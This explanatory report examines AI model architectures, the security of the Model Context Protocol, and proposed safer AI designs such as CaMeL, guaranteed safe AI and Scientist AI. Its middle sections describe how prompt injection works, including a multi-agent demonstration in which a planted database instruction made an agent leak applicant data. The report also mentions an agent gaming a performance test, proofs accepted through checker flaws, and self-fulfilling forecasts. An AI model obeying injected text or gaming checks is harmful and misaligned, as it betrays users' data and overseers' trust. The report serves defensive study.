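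In October 2025, two Chinese developers reached opposite conclusions within days of each other. Moonshot AI trained a hybrid called Kimi Linear and a full-attention model in the same way on 1.4 trillion tokens. The company reported that the hybrid performed better overall, needed up to 75% less memory to store earlier text, and generated text up to six times as fast at a context length of a million tokens.

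MiniMax had gone the other way. Its large models of January and June 2025 used a form of attention that needs less computation in seven out of eight layers, but its M2 model returned to full attention in every layer. The company explained the change in a post titled *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Its earlier hybrids had looked just as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning, which those tests had not revealed.

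MiniMax also gave software and hardware reasons. Its attention method that needed less computation was held up by memory access much of the time, even in training. It was sensitive to rounding when engineers stored its summary with fewer digits, and it did not yet work well with two common ways of saving time. One reuses earlier calculations when several requests begin with the same text, and the other has a small model draft text for the large one to check. Engineers had spent years solving these problems for ordinary attention.

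MiniMax's experience therefore supports both explanations. The reasoning problem counts against the design itself, while the missing software is the kind of disadvantage that Hooker describes. The company did not say how much each contributed, so it might have rejected the hybrid even with good software.

Other developers have continued with hybrids in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three layers of a method related to Mamba-2 for each layer of full attention. SemiAnalysis used it to test Google's TPUs through TorchTPU, so this hybrid already runs on chips other than Nvidia's. Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba-2 with a small number of attention layers. This counts against a simple version of the hardware lottery, since Nvidia is publishing alternatives to the transformers its chips supposedly favor. Hybrids are still not the norm, and the makers of the leading closed models publish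 too little about their designs for outsiders to count how many use one.

### Converting a trained transformer

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so a developer with a good transformer has a reason to keep it. Conversion reduces that cost by training a model with a new design to copy the transformer. Conversion is the nearest equivalent to an emulator such as Apple's Rosetta.

In *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), Junxiong Wang and colleagues replaced some of the attention layers in Llama 3 with layers of Mamba, a state-space model, and kept the rest. Attention and state-space models can both work with a query, a key and a value, so the team started each Mamba layer from the weights that produced these three in the transformer. They then trained the new model to give the same answers as the original.

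The best converted model with half its attention layers left scored 7.35 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with about 8 for the original. Quality fell as the team removed more attention. The conversion used about 20 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the 15 trillion in Llama 3's original training. Its share of the original computation was slightly higher, at about 0.18%, because the old model has to run alongside the new one. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running the old model adds two.

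Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, needed much less training. They first trained each new layer to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaced, then trained the whole model to match the original's predictions, and finally trained it on longer texts. This took 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of the number used to train the original models, and converting a model with 72 billion weights cost under $2,000. The converted models have no ordinary attention. They scored close to the originals on several tests but several points lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

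| Conversion | New design | Tokens used | Share of original training tokens | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Mamba in the Llama* | Half attention, half Mamba | 20 billion | 0.13% | 7.35 instead of about 8 in conversation |
| *RADLADS* | No ordinary attention | 0.35–0.7 billion | Under 0.005% | Several points lower on MMLU |
| Dream 7B (2025) | Diffusion | 580 billion | About 3% | Slightly lower on most tests |
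| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (2025) | Attention to about 2,000 selected tokens | 946 billion | About 6% | About the same |

DeepSeek's conversion matters most commercially, because the company replaced a leading model with the converted one and cut its prices. It was also the most conservative, since the model still uses attention and only skips the tokens that seem least relevant. Across these four cases, the conversions that used more training lost less quality, but the designs and tests differ too much to show that the extra training was the reason.

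A converted model is a less faithful copy than an emulated program. Rosetta has to produce the same results as the original processor, or programs will fail. A converted model's answers are only similar to the original's, and may differ most on tasks that nobody tested. Short exams are a poor test of a design known to have trouble recalling details from long texts. Developers would also need to repeat their safety tests, because a converted model may no longer refuse dangerous requests.

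Conversion works best when the new design resembles the old one. In these examples, the new models kept most of the transformer's weights and changed mainly how they use earlier text. A design without similar layers could still learn from a transformer's answers, but it would start with untrained weights and probably need far more training.

### Does the transformer persist because it is better?

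The language results do not fit well with the idea that chips and software are the main reason for the transformer's success. If they were, fair comparisons should find better designs that developers still ignore. Pure state-space models are weak at recall because their memory is fixed in size, and this weakness would remain on any chip. Hybrids correct most of it, and large developers have begun to use them.

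Comparisons can still favor the established design. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, note that researchers have spent years learning how to get good results from the leading methods, so a new one starts with less software and less practical knowledge. Their example is image recognition, where transformers had overtaken convolutional networks. The older networks became competitive again when engineers added some of the newer techniques to them, so part of the transformer's lead had come from better engineering that either design could use. The same could be true of language models, and a comparison that uses the same data and number of weights does not correct for differences in engineering.

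Researchers have also tested mainly designs that already suit GPUs. The first version of Mamba relied on a calculation that made little use of a GPU's matrix multiplication circuits. Dao and Gu reorganized this calculation for Mamba-2 to use those circuits more, which made the design's central step two to eight times as fast. A design that nobody can reorganize in this way may never be scaled up enough for a fair comparison.

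Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, goes further and argues that the economics of GPUs, not merit, made the transformer the default for text, images and sound. Seol bases this mainly on the brain, whose regions differ in structure according to what they do. But machines can work well without copying biology, as aircraft do without flapping their wings, so we cannot conclude from the brain's structure that a more varied model would do better on the same task.

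The evidence is against lock-out for designs close to the transformer. Developers can mix them with attention, run them on existing chips and convert trained models to them at a small fraction of the original training cost. MiniMax's difficulties suggest that immature software delays such designs, but probably by a year or two rather than permanently. For designs that do not rely on matrix multiplication, lock-out is possible but unproven, because nobody has shown that one of them would be better. Researchers could look for signs of it by training small versions and comparing their quality with that of transformers trained with the same number of arithmetic operations, ignoring running time. If one of these designs consistently did better as the models grew, and lost out to the transformer only because today's chips ran it slowly, that would be the first strong evidence for Hooker's theory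 among language models.

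## Can security be added to AI agent interfaces after they have spread?

A few large companies choose most of the world's AI chips and model designs, but thousands of businesses and hobbyists have built on agent interfaces. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how AI applications find and call outside tools. MCP is the part of the AI stack that most resembles the 8086. Its designers assembled it from existing conventions in a few months, it spread very fast, and its first version lacked security rules that users soon needed.

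### How MCP works

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began designing MCP at Anthropic in the summer of 2024, and the company released it as open source on 25 November, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Before MCP, developers had to build a custom connection for every new source of data, as *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Anthropic, 2024) explained. If 10 applications each need to reach 100 services, developers must build 1,000 connectors. With a shared interface, they need only 110, one for each application and one for each service.

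A program that offers tools through MCP is called a server, and the part of the AI application that connects to it is the client. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024), published on the day of the launch, describes the first working version, in which Anthropic's desktop application started servers on the user's own computer. Client and server exchanged messages in JSON-RPC, an older convention for calling a function in another program by sending it text. Running servers locally helps explain why the designers left out authentication, meaning a check on who is calling. A server has little need for that check when the user's own computer has just started it. The need became serious once developers put servers on the internet.

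Each server sends the client a list of its tools, with a name, a description in ordinary language and the required inputs for each one. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the inputs. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, published this example of a call with the version of July 2026:

| Part of the message | Content |
|---|---|
| Protocol version | 2026-07-28 |
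| Type of request | Call a tool |
| Name of the tool | search |
| Input | "otters" |
| Sender | An application called "my-app", version 1.0 |

The server runs the search and returns the results, and the client adds them to the text the model is working on.

Developers adopted MCP partly because, as Padilla (2026) argues in *Exposed by Design*, anyone can easily put a server in front of an existing database or web service. The major model providers adopted it too, so a company that wrote one server could reach the users of several competing assistants. In December 2025 MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, so Anthropic's competitors do not have to build on a standard that Anthropic alone controls.

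MCP's main software libraries had more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so the number of developers is far smaller. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August were 98 times their January level. A single request for help preparing for a meeting can produce calls to a calendar, a chat service, an email account and a document store. These figures come from MCP's own promoters, but outside researchers have also found rapid growth. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in the official public registry in August. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found 49,562 entries there in late October, though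 the two counts may not be strictly comparable.

### Four rounds of repairs

The maintainers have changed the authentication rules in every version since the first. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, lists the changes, which come down to this:

| Version | Authentication |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules; developers made their own arrangements |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth |
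| June 2025 | Clients must state which service a token is for |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for applications to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Applications must check which login service has answered them |

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. The user logs in at the service and approves the access, and the application receives a token to send with each call. The June 2025 change was designed to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens meant for other services.

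These changes required no new research. The maintainers applied rules that web developers already used to the connection between client and server, so the tools behind the server could stay as they were. But Padilla notes that OAuth is still optional, and a server with no authentication can follow the standard. Akamai, an internet company that sells security products, judged that the July 2026 version removed several old weaknesses, but warned that it leaves developers to protect new features, such as background tasks, themselves.

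The July version also broke compatibility. Earlier versions began every connection with a handshake, after which some servers had to store information about each client. The maintainers removed the handshake and put the necessary information in each request, so that any available machine can answer it. A client that supports only the new version cannot work with a server that supports only the old ones. Intel has avoided a break like this since the 8086. MCP's maintainers could risk it because one program can support both versions and they have set no date for retiring the old ones.

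### How many servers have caught up?

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of live servers. It found 7,973 servers on the internet by May 2026, more than a year after OAuth entered the standard. About 41% had no authentication, 30% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed key or token. In a random sample of the servers without authentication, most seemed to be tests or demonstrations. But one was a company server meant for internal use, and it gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records.

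Other surveys give very different figures because they looked at different servers. Padilla tested 414 in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, but some of those may have used keys, and servers that demand a login are harder to test. Kraishan used an automated tool to scan the source code of 14,353 servers and flagged 9.6% as open to the network without authentication. Hand checks showed that about three in ten of these warnings were false, which lowers the share to about 7%. But many of the scanned programs run only on their users' own computers, where the problem hardly arises. Zhou and colleagues' figures are the best guide to servers that strangers can reach.

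Using OAuth did not make a server safe either. Zhou and colleagues examined in detail 119 OAuth servers that let unknown applications register automatically, and found at least one flaw in each. The most common flaws involved this automatic registration and affected 96.6% of the servers. Because the team chose only servers with this feature, the percentage does not apply to OAuth servers generally. The maintainers marked the feature as obsolete in July 2026 and plan to remove it in a later version.

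Hosting companies may spread the repairs faster than individual developers can. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) covers 179 server addresses from two registries. Among servers on commercial hosting platforms, 94.6% enforced OAuth at the platform's gateway. Cloudflare hosted 85.5% of the servers the study could reach. A few such companies could protect most of their customers by changing a default setting, much as companies that manage domain names in bulk spread DNSSEC in the Netherlands and Sweden.

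Wang and colleagues measured how quickly servers move to a new version by contacting the same 1,000 randomly chosen registry entries in October and November 2026. In November, they could identify the supported versions for 549 servers. Of these, 400 (73%) supported only the old versions, 123 supported both old and new, and 26 supported only the new one. Seventeen servers were still using the launch version, which has no authentication rules. These results leave out many of the better-protected servers, because the researchers could identify versions only on servers that answered without a login.

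The share of old-only servers had been 80% in October, but part of the fall came from a failure at one host that took 46 of them offline. Among the 422 old-only servers that Wang and colleagues could compare in both months, 27 (6.4%) added the new version, and 16 of those were under a single domain. Without that domain, 11 out of 406 (2.7%) added it. If the rate stayed at 2.7% a month, half of the old-only servers would add the new version in about two years. At 6.4% a month, half would add it in ten or eleven months. One month of data is too little to choose between these estimates.

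Old versions persist partly because upgrades are slow, but also because developers are evidently still publishing servers that use the old protocol. In October, 499 of the 1,000 servers supported only the old versions. Wang and colleagues could check the history of 991 entries, and 581 of those had joined the registry since about late August, after the new version came out. That leaves at most 419 older entries, so at least 80 of the 499 servers were new to the registry, and the true number is probably much higher. Some may have been running before their owners listed them. Others may use the old protocol because their developers started from older libraries and examples.

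Clients have been slow to change too. Wang and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which only 95 of 341 clients supported a way of carrying messages that MCP had introduced that March. They advise developers of new clients to keep supporting the old versions, because their users would otherwise lose access to most of these servers. That is sensible for each developer, but it leaves server operators with little reason to upgrade. The makers of the main AI applications could press them to upgrade by showing warnings, as browser makers did for HTTPS.

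A company can also protect old servers without changing them by putting a gateway in front of them, a single program that all calls must pass through. The gateway checks who is calling and what they may do, and it keeps a record. According to Dhamsania, both Microsoft and the US National Security Agency recommend this arrangement. The July 2026 version makes it easier because every request names the tool outside the main message, so the gateway can decide whether to allow the call without opening the message.

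### Why a login does not stop prompt injection

Authentication establishes who is calling a server, but not whether a model can safely act on the text the server returns. A user may log in to an email account securely and still find messages from strangers there. When an agent reads one of these messages, the stranger's words enter the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. Prompt injection happens when the model treats some of the stranger's words as instructions. If the agent can also send email or move money, the stranger may be able to make it do so.

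Language models have nothing like the 432's division between access descriptors and ordinary data. Developers mark which text comes from the user and train the model to prioritize it, but training produces only a tendency, and the model can still fail to do so. Padilla points out that models also treat tool descriptions as trustworthy, although anyone who runs a server can write them.

Dhamsania reports that only two of the ten categories in a well-known list of MCP security risks involve text that the agent reads. The other eight are more familiar problems, such as stolen passwords and excessive permissions. This suggests that engineers already know how to fix most kinds of weakness in MCP, but it doesn't show how much harm each kind does.

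Most defenses against prompt injection try to make the model harder to fool. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides these into extra training, which teaches the model to ignore instructions from outside sources, and input processing, which filters suspicious text or marks it as untrusted. Both are easy to add to existing agents but can't guarantee protection, because they generally depend on what a model has learned and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 500 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%.

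Applications can also ask the user before doing anything risky. The July 2026 version of MCP makes this easier because a server can now reply that it needs an answer, and the client can repeat the call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this to ask users to confirm queries that would delete data. The method works only if people read the questions, and someone who sees dozens a day may start approving them without reading them.

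### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

The Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that limits the damage a fooled model can do. CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models, only one of which sees untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains CaMeL's parts.

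Suppose a user writes, "Email Dana a summary of Tuesday's meeting notes." CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A planning model, which sees the user's request and the list of tools but not the notes, writes a short program. The program finds the notes, asks for a summary, looks up Dana's address in the user's contacts and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
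3. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. This model is quarantined, meaning that it has no tools and cannot send anything.
4. The interpreter labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. The summary inherits its label from the notes, so only people who may read the notes may read the summary.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that developers have written for this tool. The policy checks the labels and allows the email only if Dana may read the notes.

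Suppose somebody has slipped an instruction into the notes to send them to an outsider. The planning model finished its program without seeing the notes, so the program contains no such step. The instruction might affect the quarantined model's output, but that model can only produce a strange summary, which the interpreter handles as text.

The labels guard against a different attack. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary "to whoever took the notes", the recipient's name would have to come from the notes. An attacker who edited the notes could then change the recipient without changing the program. With a suitable policy, the interpreter would refuse to send the email, because the label does not list the new recipient as a permitted reader of the notes.

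Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities. Unlike the 432's access descriptors, they stay with the data and restrict where it may go.

### What CaMeL guarantees, and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues state the central guarantee, which is that the agent can call tools only in ways the original program allows, and that only trusted information shapes that program. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. The interpreter enforces this guarantee, so it holds even if an attack on the quarantined model succeeds completely.

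CaMeL does not make the summary accurate. An attacker could still put false figures in the notes, and CaMeL would deliver them to Dana. Its protection for data also depends on the quality of the policies. If nobody has written a rule about who may receive meeting notes, the interpreter cannot restrict who gets them.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, such as handling email and payments, in which some of the material contains planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, while the same kind of agent without protection completed 84%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable and reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks. "Comparable" is a little generous, since a company running 1,000 such tasks a day would see about 70 more fail.

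CaMeL probably loses more on open-ended work. A programming agent often has to read each error message before it can decide what to try next, so it cannot write the whole program in advance. The same is true if a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests. A developer could let the planning model read the untrusted text and revise the program, but this gives up the guarantee.

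Nikolaou and colleagues identified another limitation of CaMeL, which checks its policies only when the agent is about to use a tool. If the tenth step of a program would break a rule, the agent completes the first nine before CaMeL stops it, which may leave the job half done. CaMeL also has no good way to express a rule that something must eventually happen, such as the agent closing every incident report it opens.

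Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before it runs. It maps every path the agent could take and uses established verification software to search for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends a description of the path to the planning model, which can then correct the program, for example by adding a missing request for approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. Because the check handles loops conservatively, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

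### When one agent gives orders to another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with a lead agent that calls the others as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL does not protect the whole group. In their demonstration, one agent fetched information about job applicants from a database. The lead agent had it summarized and asked a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. The first two agents correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but the third treated the lead agent's entire message, including the summary, as its user's request. Its planning model therefore trusted an instruction planted in the database, and the agent also sent the information to an outsider.

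They also proved that the problem is general. Under a mild assumption about what users may request, any such group with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data violates the guarantee for some request, even if each agent satisfies it individually.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions that the sending agent's planning model wrote, and the other carries data along with its labels. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on an extended version of AgentDojo with five language models:

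| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

They used no data policies in these tests, so the improvement came entirely from separating instructions and data. The second channel probably helps more than the difference between 0.2% and 0.0% suggests, because an attacker who knew about the weakness would target it, as the researchers did in their own demonstration. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks than unprotected agents, but the loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest with the strongest ones. Models have kept improving, so the seven-point loss that Debenedetti and colleagues measured in 2025 may now be smaller on the same tasks. Open-ended work will remain difficult even with better models, because a planner can't take account of text it isn't allowed to see.

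### Can CaMeL work with existing MCP servers?

CaMeL works with existing kinds of models and existing tools. The interpreter runs inside the AI application, between the models and the servers, and the servers receive ordinary calls. An application's maker can therefore protect its own users without waiting for thousands of server operators to change anything.

But CaMeL depends on trustworthy tool descriptions, because the planning model reads them before it writes the program, and MCP doesn't guarantee that they are trustworthy. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry and found that 40.6% had changed what they advertised, such as their description or web address, without changing the names that identify them. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a server's operator could rewrite one without the change appearing there. An application that used CaMeL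 with MCP would have to keep a copy of every reviewed description and stop using any tool whose description had changed. A gateway could do the same for a whole company. This would be a nuisance, because most of the changes are presumably harmless.

The labels are harder to supply. A server that returns an email or a document generally does not reliably report who wrote each part and who may read it. According to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2025), the second version of MCP let servers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but these marks describe the tool and not the data, and the application has to trust the server to set them correctly. The interpreter must therefore use crude labels, for example by treating everything in a mailbox as untrusted and private. With such labels, strict policies would block many legitimate emails, while loose ones would let private data out.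 A company could write good policies for five internal tools that it knows well, but the developer of a general assistant could not write them for each of the thousands of servers it connects to.

CaMeL seems to have had little commercial use so far. The number of existing MCP servers can't be the main obstacle, because CaMeL can call them as they are. More likely reasons are the tasks that agents can no longer complete with CaMeL and the work of writing policies, both of which would put off customers even if MCP had never existed. MCP's head start matters more for the labels. The maintainers could add a standard way to label data, and the July 2026 version already includes a formal system for optional extensions. But each server's operator would have to add the labels, and judging by Wang and colleagues' figures, that could take years.

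## Are the proposed successor designs actually safer?

CaMeL has been tested for both how many attacks it stops and how many tasks it can no longer complete. Few other proposals for safer AI have been tested in both ways. As with the 432, excluding a design counts as lock-out only if that design is better. That condition applies to guaranteed safe AI, which requires a proof before an AI may act, to Scientist AI, which estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals, and to models whose inner workings people can understand. It also applies to today's models, which do much of their reasoning in readable text, an advantage that a successor could lose.

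### How guaranteed safe AI would work

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing cannot show that a powerful AI is safe, because testers may miss the inputs that make it fail. Although OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper proposes surrounding the AI with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks, ideally by proof, that the AI's proposed actions meet the specification in every situation the world model allows. None of the AI's output takes effect until the verifier approves it.

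Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a water tank 300 cm deep, and the specification is that the tank must never overflow. According to the world model, the water rises by at most 2 cm a minute and the valve takes 3 minutes to close. This makes it easy to prove that starting to close the valve at 290 cm is safe, because the water can rise only another 6 cm. But if the world model left out rain that adds another 4 cm a minute, the water rises 18 cm before the valve shuts and the tank overflows, even though the proof was correct.

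Under guaranteed safe AI, the verifier checks only the plan and proof that the AI supplies. The model can stay as opaque as it is now, provided that it can produce both. This answers one objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The speaker, who maintains the widely used software-testing program Hypothesis, argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for anyone to verify.

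The name "guaranteed safe AI" covers a wide range of methods. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5, where level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect and level 3 is a model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10, where level 1 is informal testing and level 9 is a proven upper limit on the chance of failure. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8. Their position paper reports no experiments. Its examples range from translating computer code, which is nearly within reach, to stabilizing the climate, for which nobody could write an adequate world model today.

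### Can anyone write the world model?

The talk's main objection is that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches reality. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay from 2024, illustrates this with the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of faults in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. One analysis the essay cites attributes about 20% of the risk on Mars missions to software, so flawless software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

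Biology is harder still. One proposed example of guaranteed safe AI is a machine that makes DNA only after verifying that the risk of harmful use is low enough. But according to the essay, a leading research group in 2022 could simulate a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Predicting what a new virus would do to a human body is far harder.

Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. A world model can include a figure for its own unreliability. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

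(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 1 in 1,000, that probability is 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. They therefore suggest approving an AI's actions for short periods, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup system ready to take over. They also point out that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model they are at least written down. Written assumptions would help regulators but can still be false, and the value of ε is itself an estimate that nobody can prove.

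A narrower aim is easier to defend. Proving that a DNA machine cannot make certain pathogens requires a list of those pathogens, but not a model of the human body. Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, argued similarly in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers do not have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify.

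Another commenter accepted this for a program's own behavior but not for its effects on everything else. A proof can show that a program never overruns its memory, but not that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, because the proof would have to describe that bug. This is probably the practical limit. Guaranteed safe AI is plausible for systems that engineers design from the start, but speculative for an AI that deals freely with people and with other organizations' computers.

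### Britain narrows its program

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a program based on these ideas, called Safeguarded AI. The program has run since mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its director, Ammann, explains in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original aim was to show AI doing valuable work in critical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

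ARIA's Safeguarded AI program has changed a great deal. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency would not fund a special team to train AI models for the work, because it expected ordinary models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this into tools for writing and checking world models, specifications and proofs. It then canceled a planned round of projects on physical systems. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and *Safeguarded AI*, the program's web page, says that events have disproved the idea that companies might not release high-risk AI openly. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to prove software and hardware secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code on millions of Android devices.

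ARIA's new plan may well do more good by 2027 than the old one would have. But most of the money now goes into making the software around AI trustworthy, and less into a different way of deploying AI itself. ARIA dropped its more ambitious plans because AI was improving faster than the program could, not because customers were tied to existing systems, so this is not a case of lock-out.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

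Proving software correct used to take too much work for most projects. seL4, the core of a small operating system, has fewer than 10,000 lines of C, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years. Ammann notes that seL4 and other verified components held up when testers attacked them in real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

AI has made such proofs much less work to produce. In 2024 Omohundro passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the forecast was not too optimistic. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes how this works for cryptographic code already in use. Software translates the Rust code into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Existing libraries supply the mathematical definition of what the code should do, and two AI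 provers help fill in the proofs.

The most informative test so far is of lean-zip, a version of the common compression software zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an April 2026 test in which Claude attacked the program with the proofs removed and without being told that anyone had verified it. Claude's tools ran the program more than 105 million times on deliberately awkward inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, although such errors have troubled zlib for decades.

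They did find two faults elsewhere. The agents had not verified the part that reads archive headers, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes could crash the program as it tried to reserve the space. The other fault was in the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, it reserves n + 24. If the size listed in a file is 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number that a 64-bit processor can hold, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them.

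Even the proof checker can be wrong. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) records a flaw, fixed in July, that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proved, even a false one. A second checker, written by other people, did not have that flaw. But Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the flaw, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a different flaw in the second checker. Such flaws hardly matter to a mathematician who wants to know the truth, but they matter more when the checker is a gatekeeper for an AI, because training may have rewarded the AI for getting its proofs accepted by whatever means.

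Better provers also do little to improve the specification. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish a requirement gap, between what people want and what they have written down, from a model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one. In their main example, an agent had to speed up a program that stores data, and made it six times as fast by not storing the data. The test values were predictable, so the program could recompute them when needed. It passed every test and could also have passed a formal proof, because nobody had thought to specify that a storage program must store what its users give it.

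AI can also draft specifications, but less reliably than it finds proofs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal statements usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. Ammann accepts that as proofs become automatic, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must check carefully. The advances of 2026 have largely solved the verifier's problem for ordinary software, but the other two components remain about as hard as they were.

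### Scientist AI predicts instead of acting

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to avoid the dangers of AI agents by building a system that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. One part proposes theories to explain the available data, and the other answers questions by weighing those theories. The system has no aims in the world. It could help researchers or serve as a guardrail that checks what an ordinary agent proposes to do.

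*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. Suppose two theories fit what the predictor knows. One, with a probability of 90%, is that the patch is sound and has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage. The other, with a probability of 10%, is that it contains a mistake and has a 20% chance. The predictor combines them:

chance of an outage = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

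If the company tolerates a risk of 1%, the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed the patch.

A predictor could still cause harm if it learned to influence events. An election forecast may discourage one side's supporters from voting, so a system rewarded in training for correct forecasts might learn to publish forecasts that make themselves come true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore requires "consequence-invariant" training, in which no version of the predictor gains an advantage from the effects of its predictions. Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking the predictor about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect.

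The evidence for these safety claims is theoretical. The 2026 paper offers two semi-formal arguments, one that the predictions will be accurate and one that the system's outputs will be safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the paper's publisher is a nonprofit and that Bengio led the team that wrote it. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. Until that work produces results, nobody can say how much accuracy the design sacrifices or how much money it costs.

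Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer as it gets more computing power, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing brings the network closer to it. This argument depends on how close a real network gets, and the network's errors are likely to be largest in unfamiliar situations, where a guardrail matters most. LawZero could test this by training a Scientist AI and an ordinary model with the same computing budget and comparing their forecasts of harm, including for actions that an agent had chosen because they looked harmless.

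### What if people want agents?

The talk on formal verification also calls any AI that only answers questions an "unstable proposal". With a few lines of code, a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would work best and passing the answer to a robot. The growth of MCP has shown that many people want this.

Bengio and colleagues answer that Scientist AI can work alongside agents as a guardrail. It can also help design experiments without becoming an agent, by estimating what each experiment would reveal. Using it as a guardrail addresses the objection about demand but weakens the claim to safety, because the company still runs an ordinary agent, which is as dangerous as before whenever the guardrail makes a mistake. The company also has to pay for a second powerful model.

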